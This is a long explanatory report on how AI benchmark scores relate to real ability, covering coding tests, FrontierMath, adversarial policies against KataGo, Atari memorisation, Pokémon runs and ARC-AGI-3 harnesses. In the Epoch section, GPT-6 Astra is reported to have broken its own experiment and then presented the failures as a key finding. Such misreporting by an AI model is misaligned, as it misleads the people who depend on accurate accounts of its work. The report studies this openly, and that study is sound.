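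Results for newer models still vary widely between coding tests. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists Anthropic's scores for Claude Fable 5 as 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which uses private code licensed from companies, reports 38.8% for Fable 5.1. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so that score could easily be 20 points off. The low scores on harder tests mean that 95.5% can't be read as the share of all software work that Fable 5 can do, though they don't make the easier test invalid.

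### Other comparisons with real work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in five areas including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Epoch AI says it gave each model about as much background as a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for human work, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in Hong's November test.

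The models may still have been improving at this work even though they failed the standard. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a tester removes each task once models have mastered it, the average can stay at 65% while models take over more of the work.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen clearly. The benchmark consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the benchmark came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Scale AI found that 46% of the failed submissions were below a professional standard and 36% were incomplete or malformed, such as truncated videos or empty folders.

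Fable 5 has since reached 15.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also ran in a better harness, which may explain part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this benchmark and two similar ones to correlate with practical usefulness. They warn that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could do a whole job.

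*Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* argues for measuring the effect on users directly. METR did this with open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed them down, at a time when leading models could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. In a newer pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The newer model was more useful in this pilot, but the pilot covers only one task, with a result that is easy to measure.

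### FrontierMath and the open problems

FrontierMath's scores rose faster than almost anyone expected. They were about 2% at the benchmark's release, and by October 2025 the best single run that Epoch AI had seen scored 29%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives 40% for the end of 2025 and 94% for September 2026.

Some of the last jump came from Epoch AI's correction of the benchmark in June. Only about 57% of the old main set was sound, so a model that solved 40% of all the problems may already have been solving up to 70% of the sound ones. Even a rise from 70% to 94% is large, and in mathematics there is unusually strong evidence from outside the benchmark that the improvement was real.

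In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the Millennium Prize problems. Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026) reports that AI agents found the proof and a computer checked it. By October, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Models can't have memorised the answers, because nobody knew them. The Navier–Stokes result is also a proof, which FrontierMath's format doesn't ask for. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, and had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

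This evidence shows that mathematical ability rose a great deal, but not how much ability each point on FrontierMath represents. Measuring that would require comparing individual models' scores with their success on the same list of open problems.

Todd also compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

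A benchmark score can beat a forecast because of gaming, so Todd's figures from outside the benchmarks are better evidence that ability has risen. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that there would be no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

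Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that another group of forecasters' median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. The group's median for Cybench, the hacking test, was 20 points too low.

### Telling the two cases apart

A rise in score (ΔS) is the sum of a rise in ability (ΔA) and a rise in test-specific advantage (ΔL). Greater ability should show up wherever people test it or use it. A test-specific advantage should disappear in settings that lack the feature that caused it, so where a gain appears suggests its cause.

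| Where the gain appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only on the original items | The model has seen the answers |
| Also on new items of the same kind, but not on differently built tests | Practice on the format, or a flaw in a shared grader |
| Also on differently built tests, but not in real work | A real ability, but narrower than the benchmark's name |
| In real work too | The named ability has risen |

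Testers first need to adjust for differences in difficulty between the old and new tests. Epoch AI's experiment with the strategy video game Slay the Spire is an example. The game is nearly ten years old, so models' training data probably includes a lot about it, but its sequel came out only in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate proves little by itself.

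Epoch AI estimates that top human players win 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel. This is a rise of 1.2 on the scale ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the win rate. If GPT-6 Astra's result rose by the same amount, it would win 41% of runs in the sequel. It actually wins 35%, which is not far below, so most of its skill seems to have carried over. But people have had much less time to practise the sequel, so the sequel may be even easier than their win rates suggest, and the model's shortfall may be somewhat larger.

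For real work, the change in a score matters more than its level. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the repairs that pass a benchmark's tests. If a model's score rises from 40% to 60%, the share of problems it repairs acceptably rises from 20% to 30%. The score overstates that share by a factor of two both times, but both figures grow by half. To find out whether they do grow together, researchers need results for many models, and METR's five were too few. They also need an outcome that developers aren't aiming at. The Remote Labor Index has a public leaderboard, so developers may start to tune their models for freelance projects too.

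Agreement between tests is the easiest check, because most of the data already exist. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that different tests of mathematical reasoning, such as MATH, AIME and FrontierMath, should agree to some degree if they measure the same thing. It describes this with a latent factor model, in which a hidden ability contributes to every score and each test adds its own errors.

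Convergence alone is weak evidence, though, because large new models beat small old ones at nearly everything, so even scores on a mathematics test and a translation test will be correlated. Checking whether models of similar overall strength perform differently across fields is more informative. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example that a single overall score would have hidden. On separate versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

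Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals instead of looking for one definitive measure. Disagreement between the signals can also be useful. It led Poolside to discover that its model was copying solutions.

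## What did chess, Go, Atari and Pokémon show about games as tests?

Games produce clear results, but a program can win without the broader ability people hoped the game would measure. The programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go could do little else. A program that loses to amateurs won 97% of its games against the strongest public Go program. On Atari, a program could score well by replaying memorised moves. The language models that finish Pokémon had guides to the game in their training data.

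### The case for games

A game has rules that everyone accepts and a score that a program can read, so nobody has to write an answer key. It requires a long series of decisions, and an early mistake can cause trouble much later. Since people already play it, researchers can measure a human baseline, and a computer can easily run most games thousands of times.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI GAMESTORE* that people design games as small versions of real activities, so the full range of human games should involve nearly every human skill. This is a reason to test AI on many games, whereas chess and Go each became famous as a stand-alone test.

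### Chess and Go

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It used chips designed for chess to examine about 200 million positions a second, and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. None of this was useful outside chess. Early AI researchers had expected that a program would need much more to beat strong players, who plan ahead, judge positions and learn from their mistakes, because they thought it would need similar abilities.

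The same approach failed in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions and no simple formula for who is ahead. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. One of its neural networks suggested promising moves and another estimated the chance of winning, so the program could look ahead without examining every possibility. The networks learned from human games and then from games AlphaGo played against itself.

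AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from self-play alone. DeepMind used the same training method for all three but trained a separate network for each, and skill at one game did not carry over to another. The method relied on fixed rules, a clear winner and millions of practice games, which most work outside games doesn't offer.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

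KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, also learns by self-play and is far better than any human. Its strength depends partly on "visits", the number of positions it examines before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether such a program had weaknesses that ordinary games don't reveal. They trained attacking programs by playing them against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. The attackers could use the copy to predict KataGo's replies, but in the games they could only place stones or pass, like any player.

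The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely.

The team then trained an attacker against the repaired version, and it found a different trick. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, when a single move can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still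 won 72% of 50 games.

This attacker beats KataGo in 97.3% of games but loses to amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent this, because they give each player a single number. The win rate implies a lead of about 620 Elo points over KataGo, so the attacker should beat amateurs even more easily than KataGo does.

A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

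KataGo's high rating was accurate for the opponents it had met. Wang and colleagues found these weaknesses with a search designed to look for them. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, but the team knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses before.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. KataGo soon beat the original attacker almost every time. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

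In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. In one, they alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. They trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
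|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring and gift positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same defence and attack | Same ring | 4,096 | 4% |
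| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing.

Each trained version did become good at beating the attacks it had practised against. More search also helped. The separately trained attacker that beat the nine-round version at 512 visits nearly always lost at 4,096, and the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. But a new variant of the ring, which a person would find no harder to handle, could defeat a version that had practised against many others.

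The vision transformer result suggests that the original network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely explanation, because a program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but did not test this.

### Atari and the human yardstick

The Arcade Learning Environment, released by Marc Bellemare and colleagues in 2013, lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The program receives the screen image and the score, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Success on all the games would be better evidence that a learning method is general than success at chess alone. However, researchers usually trained a fresh copy of the program on each game, so the results showed how general the method was, not how many games one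 trained program could play.

Atari games use very different scoring scales, so researchers compare each result with random play and with a person:

human-normalised score = 100 × (program − random) / (human − random).

If random play earns 200 points, a person 1,200 and the program 3,200, the program's score is 300%. The average over many games can mislead. A program that scores 10,000% on one game and 50% on the other 56 averages 225%, although it beats the person on only one. The median, 50%, describes this program better, but it would not change if the program failed completely on 20 of the 56.

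DeepMind's DQN, published in 2015, reached at least three-quarters of the human score on more than half of 49 Atari games. Some games remained difficult because they reward the player only after a long series of correct actions. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. It received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and learned when to explore and when to use what it knew. It also trained on tens of billions of video frames, and a person would need more than five years of non-stop play to get through ten billion.

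The human baseline was also modest. For DQN, it came from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) proposed using human world records instead and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might be wrong.

### Memorised moves and too few runs

The original environment had no randomness, so the same actions always led to the same screens. A program could memorize a good sequence of actions and replay it without using the screen. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Marlos Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, a program that does this. On the game Asterix it scored 6,909 points, about twice DQN's 3,501.

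The team's remedy was "sticky actions", which give the environment a 25% chance at each step of repeating the program's previous action instead of the new one. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. With sticky actions, the Brute's score on Asterix fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. On Beam Rider, the Brute was far behind DQN even without sticky actions, so memorisation worked better on some games than on others.

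*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, turns sticky actions on by default. This penalises replayed moves and usually lowered scores in the framework's tests, but a newer method called Rainbow still beat DQN. Sticky actions don't create new levels, so a program is still tested on the game it practised.

Another problem is that chance in training can make two runs of the same method produce programs of very different strength. As training required more computation, researchers made fewer runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues examined the consequences in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), mainly using Atari 100k, which allows a program about two hours of play on each of 26 games. Their fuller statistical analysis led to substantially different conclusions from those based on average scores alone.

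For example, suppose a method's score on each game has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between training runs. With three runs on each of 26 games, the standard error of its average is 30/√78, or 3.4 points. When researchers compare two such methods, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 9 points each way, so a 5-point lead could easily be luck. With 100 runs per game, the interval would extend less than 2 points each way.

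Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing such intervals. They also suggest averaging only the middle half of the results, so that a few enormous scores don't dominate the average.

### Pokémon with different amounts of help

In the first Pokémon games, the player explores towns and caves, solves puzzles, collects eight badges and wins a final series of battles. David Hershey of Anthropic began letting the company's Claude models play Pokémon Red as a side project in 2024. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Hershey said the aim was to see how Claude handled work "over a very long period of time".

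Other developers' models soon played too, and in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours and GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) argue in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that such results are not meaningfully comparable, because the games, harnesses and units of measurement all differed.

They therefore set a standard task: playing Pokémon Emerald up to the first badge. Without a harness, leading models made effectively no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. The team's harness added a route-finding tool, a store of knowledge and separate helpers for battles and puzzles. With it, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 6 to 21 hours. An average person took 1 hour 22 minutes. A model's score on this task could be close to zero or 100%, depending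 on the software around it.

The ranking of the six teams that finished in the related competition depended on whether it was by time or by number of actions. Team Heatz was fastest, at 40 minutes, and used 1,608 actions. Team Deepest came fifth on time but needed only 649 actions. The game kept running while the programs computed their next action, so slow, careful decisions hurt a team's time but could improve its action count.

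Giving every model the same set-up doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. *Orak* (2025) tested 12 models on Pokémon Red. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 83.3, and eight models tied at zero. Adding screenshots to the text description of the game didn't change Gemini's score, so the score didn't depend on the model's ability to read the screen.

Vision mattered much more in Hershey's project, which gave Claude less help than similar projects gave other models, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*. In *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Bradshaw (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 reached the last cave in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. It had to push boulders onto floor switches that Bradshaw believes it could not see. A commenter who had watched the run said the model saw the switches but often dismissed them as decoration. Although every move was public, observers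 couldn't agree on whether the model's vision or its reasoning had failed.

Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Its harness was also new and had tools to enlarge parts of the screen and store screenshots. Bradshaw doubts that these tools were decisive, because the model could see the switches without zooming in. That is plausible, but nobody had tested the older models in the new harness. The step counts aren't comparable either, because Opus 4.7 could press more buttons per step.

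### Playing from memory

Pokémon's popularity is also a problem because the web is full of guides to the game. Bradshaw writes that the first Gemini run got further than an early Claude model simply because Gemini recalled that the player has to cut down a tree to leave one city.

A thinner harness doesn't remove this knowledge. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* announced that Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with "a minimal, vision-only harness". *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, by the blogger qingze, describes a harness that gave the model only screenshots and its own notes. With it, Fable 5 won the first badge in July 2026 after 1,785 decisions, and the run cost $65.40. This supports Anthropic's claim about the harness, but only for the first of eight badges.

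The model's notes also showed its prior knowledge of Pokémon. 141 turns before the game mentioned an item called "Oak's Parcel", the model wrote that it would have to fetch one. The game was in Chinese, and the model had been instructed not to rely on its memory of Pokémon, but it apparently couldn't set that memory aside.

In Pokémon Crystal, which is set mainly in a different region, the same model and harness failed to cross an early road in 763 turns, despite three attempts from the beginning. In FireRed, the model had crossed its first road in both directions by turn 278. The blogger attributes the difference to the model's more detailed memory of FireRed's region. With only one run of each game, the difference could also be due to a harder road in Crystal or bad luck.

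Later successes in familiar games are just as hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* puts the cost of finishing the 2007 puzzle game at $571. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports the developer's claim that Jev finished the game in under a week in September 2026. Jev chose its actions from a list, and Claude Opus 5 guided it through dead ends, so the result reflects the combined system rather than Jev alone.

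### Which problems would a new game solve?

A new game has no guides for a model to remember, and changing a game's levels between training and testing makes memorised moves useless. Fixed, well-known games lack these protections, and Pokémon is not the only one affected. In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed a model screenshots from three existing benchmarks, and it recognised every game in two of them.

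Novelty would not have protected KataGo, because its self-play produced an endless supply of new Go games. A program can also be good at a new game and nothing else if its developers have time to build it for that game. In the Pokémon competition, the leading entries in battles between programs all used specialised learning or search instead of a language model's reasoning. Testers who want to measure general ability therefore have to limit both how far entrants can prepare for the game and how much help the harness provides.

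Even if a general-purpose model wins, the result may not predict its other abilities. Karten and colleagues found that, across 16 language models, success in Pokémon battles had an average correlation of 0.45 with scores on other benchmarks. The highest correlation with any one benchmark was 0.77. They conclude that the battles measure abilities that the other tests miss. But a skill useful only in Pokémon would also produce low correlations. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the battle results with performance on real tasks that require planning against an opponent.

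Long games are also expensive to run with language models, which weakens the original argument that games are cheap to repeat. The FireRed run cost $73.50 for 2,000 turns, and the blogger estimated that a complete game would cost more than $1,000. Most of the well-known Pokémon results come from single runs. If a model finishes a game on its only attempt, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. For the same money, testers could run many short games and get a much more precise result, but they would learn less about how a model handles weeks of continuous work.

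## Do games that no model has seen resist gaming and saturation?

New games stop a model from winning with remembered moves, but they haven't delayed saturation. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games written for the benchmark, appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. More than half of the rise came with newer models, and most of the rest came from software that helps a model remember what it has worked out. Training on similar games may explain part of the newer models' gains, but outsiders can't measure how much.

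### Why ARC Prize moved on from puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the average human solving time as about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Every puzzle has its own rule, and official scores come from puzzles that developers can't download, so memorised answers should be useless.

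ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for five years. The winner of its first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and the best result in the 2024 competition was 53.5%. Then OpenAI's o3 scored up to 87.5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% a year later, in a competition where entries have to run offline on limited hardware.

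ARC Prize came to believe models had overfitted both sets, meaning that they had learned the particular kind of puzzle instead of a general skill. The private puzzles resembled the public ones, and a program can check a solution. A developer could therefore have a model repeatedly invent new puzzles, solve them and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, almost any private puzzle would be close to one the model had practised.

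A test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think gave strong evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC material. ARC's files store colours as digits. The test prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the digits, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The model could have learned this code from the training puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for anyone to use, so the test doesn't show that Google generated millions of practice puzzles. It also doesn't show how many points the training added.

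Specialised practice can greatly improve scores on this format. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, far smaller than a general-purpose language model, that its developers trained from scratch. It scored 36% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, well above the previous year's winning score.

### Games without instructions

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt for a model says only that it is playing a game and should win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The game waits for each move, so thinking slowly is not a disadvantage, as it is in the Pokémon speed contest.

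ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games. Its designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They allowed only ideas that people grasp without schooling, such as collisions, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue a goal. Each game starts with an easy level that teaches the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

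The studio also checked that its games differed from one another. Developers looked for a single program that could solve two games. If that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar.

Another check used a program that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps. Any level after the first failed the check if the program beat it. The studio also mapped the positions a player could reach and calculated the chance of winning by luck, with a limit of one in 10,000 for each level. First levels can be easier, and random play beats the opening level of one game once in 355 attempts.

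ARC Prize published 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its competition. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The private games also use many mechanics that don't appear in the public ones, so that practice on the public games helps less.

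ARC Prize contradicts itself about which games are harder. Its technical report describes the private games as much harder for both people and AI, but its current testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so semi-private scores should be higher. ARC Prize also uses the gap between public and semi-private scores to look for overfitting. The gap can't reveal overfitting unless we know how large it should be for a model that hasn't overfit.

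### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed every level on their first encounter with it, and ten people tried each game it kept. About a third of the candidates entered the benchmark.

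The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least one person has solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### How the scoring works

The score rewards a player for using few actions. For each level, ARC Prize takes everyone who completed it and uses the median number of actions as the human baseline. People who gave up don't count, which makes the baseline more demanding. If h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took, the level score is

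S = min(1.15, h/a)².

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. ARC Prize stops the run at five times the baseline, because longer runs would cost a lot and barely change the score. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count more. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth, and never solves the fifth.

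| Level | Weight | AI's actions compared with the baseline | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Equal | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Equal | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | Equal | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | Twice as many | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | Unsolved | 0 | 0 |

The total is 7 out of a possible 15, so the game's score is 47%. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Real games are longer than this example. The technical report requires at least six levels per game, and the 25 public games have 183 levels in total.

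The 1.15 in the formula gives a small bonus for beating the baseline. The technical report's text gives 115% as the highest score for a level, but its formula applies the limit before squaring, which allows 132%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the bonus can only make up for slow play on other levels, though it can still raise the score a lot. If an AI gets the full bonus on the first four levels and takes twice the baseline on the fifth, the formula gives it 96.5% for the game. It would get 85% with a true maximum of 115% per level, and 75% with no bonus.

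Published launch scores also differ. A leaderboard reproduced on the forum Elektrine gave GPT-5.4 0.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 0.2% each. The technical report, dated 20 April, gives Opus 4.6 0.5%, Gemini 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%. A changed rule or new runs could explain the difference. The order of the models meant little in either case, because in five-level games a model would score 0.5% by matching the baseline on the first level of one game in 13 and scoring nothing on any other level.

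Counting actions was partly a response to brute-force methods. ARC Prize held a preview competition in the summer of 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. The winning program, StochasticGoose, completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. It trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those actions to search for a solution. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had reached. Such methods score low under the final rule, because a program that finds the answer by trial and error has usually taken many times more actions than a human would.

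### From under 1% to 100%

The models released shortly after the launch did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores began to rise quickly in July.

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same simple interface, and a model's reasoning carries over between moves only through any notes it writes. The "provider adapter" harness uses memory features the model's developer designed. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary.

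This table gives scores on the 55 semi-private games, from ARC Prize's *Results* and the reports discussed below.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
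| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The results page doesn't label the harness used. Faisal gives the standard-harness scores for the last three models. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in that harness, so its 97.7% must come from the adapter.

News reports often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage did so, and that the like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with the adapter at six levels of reasoning effort, and 99.9% was the highest score; the lowest was 96.7%. The advance copy of OpenAI's announcement sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the score at maximum effort.

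Results on the 25 public games should be considered separately. TNW reports that the chip company NVIDIA built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level. Outsiders can download only the public games, so this result isn't comparable with the 100% in the table. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5.6 also cleared every level in August, and the makers of the agent toolkit Strands Agents report 99.95% for Opus 5.

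ARC Prize had predicted that perfect scores on the public games would mean little. At launch, it released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying moves recorded from human players. The games have no randomness, so recorded moves work every time, as they did in the original Atari environment.

### Should a model remember what it was thinking?

The two harnesses grew out of a dispute in July. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open mathematical problems but scored only 7.8% on simple-looking puzzle games. Bigio and Sanders looked through the model's attempts and found two causes in ARC Prize's harness. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also deleted the oldest part of the record when the record grew beyond 175,000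 characters.

OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and automatic summaries. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI argued that this test was fairer because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, use the same settings. It said the score had tripled, which is correct for the public games. Some readers compared the 38.3% with Sol's 7.8% or Opus 5's 30.2%, but those scores are from the semi-private games.

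ARC Prize chose a simple harness because it wants to measure how a model handles a problem nobody prepared it for, as it does with the people who come to its test centre. In an experiment described in its technical report, hired researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. On one variant of a game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored zero with or without that harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses carry their designers' knowledge of particular games and don't help with new ones.

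In his reply to OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He added that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that this is tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

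That distinction is sensible because retained reasoning contains no hint about any game, and the people who set the baseline could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The standard harness measures a narrower skill, how well a model can condense its understanding into notes. The result is still useful because every model gets the same task.

The adapter helped more than retained reasoning alone would suggest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that, with reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to keep, so the adapter must also help in another way, perhaps through its handling of long conversations.

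### Ability, practice or software?

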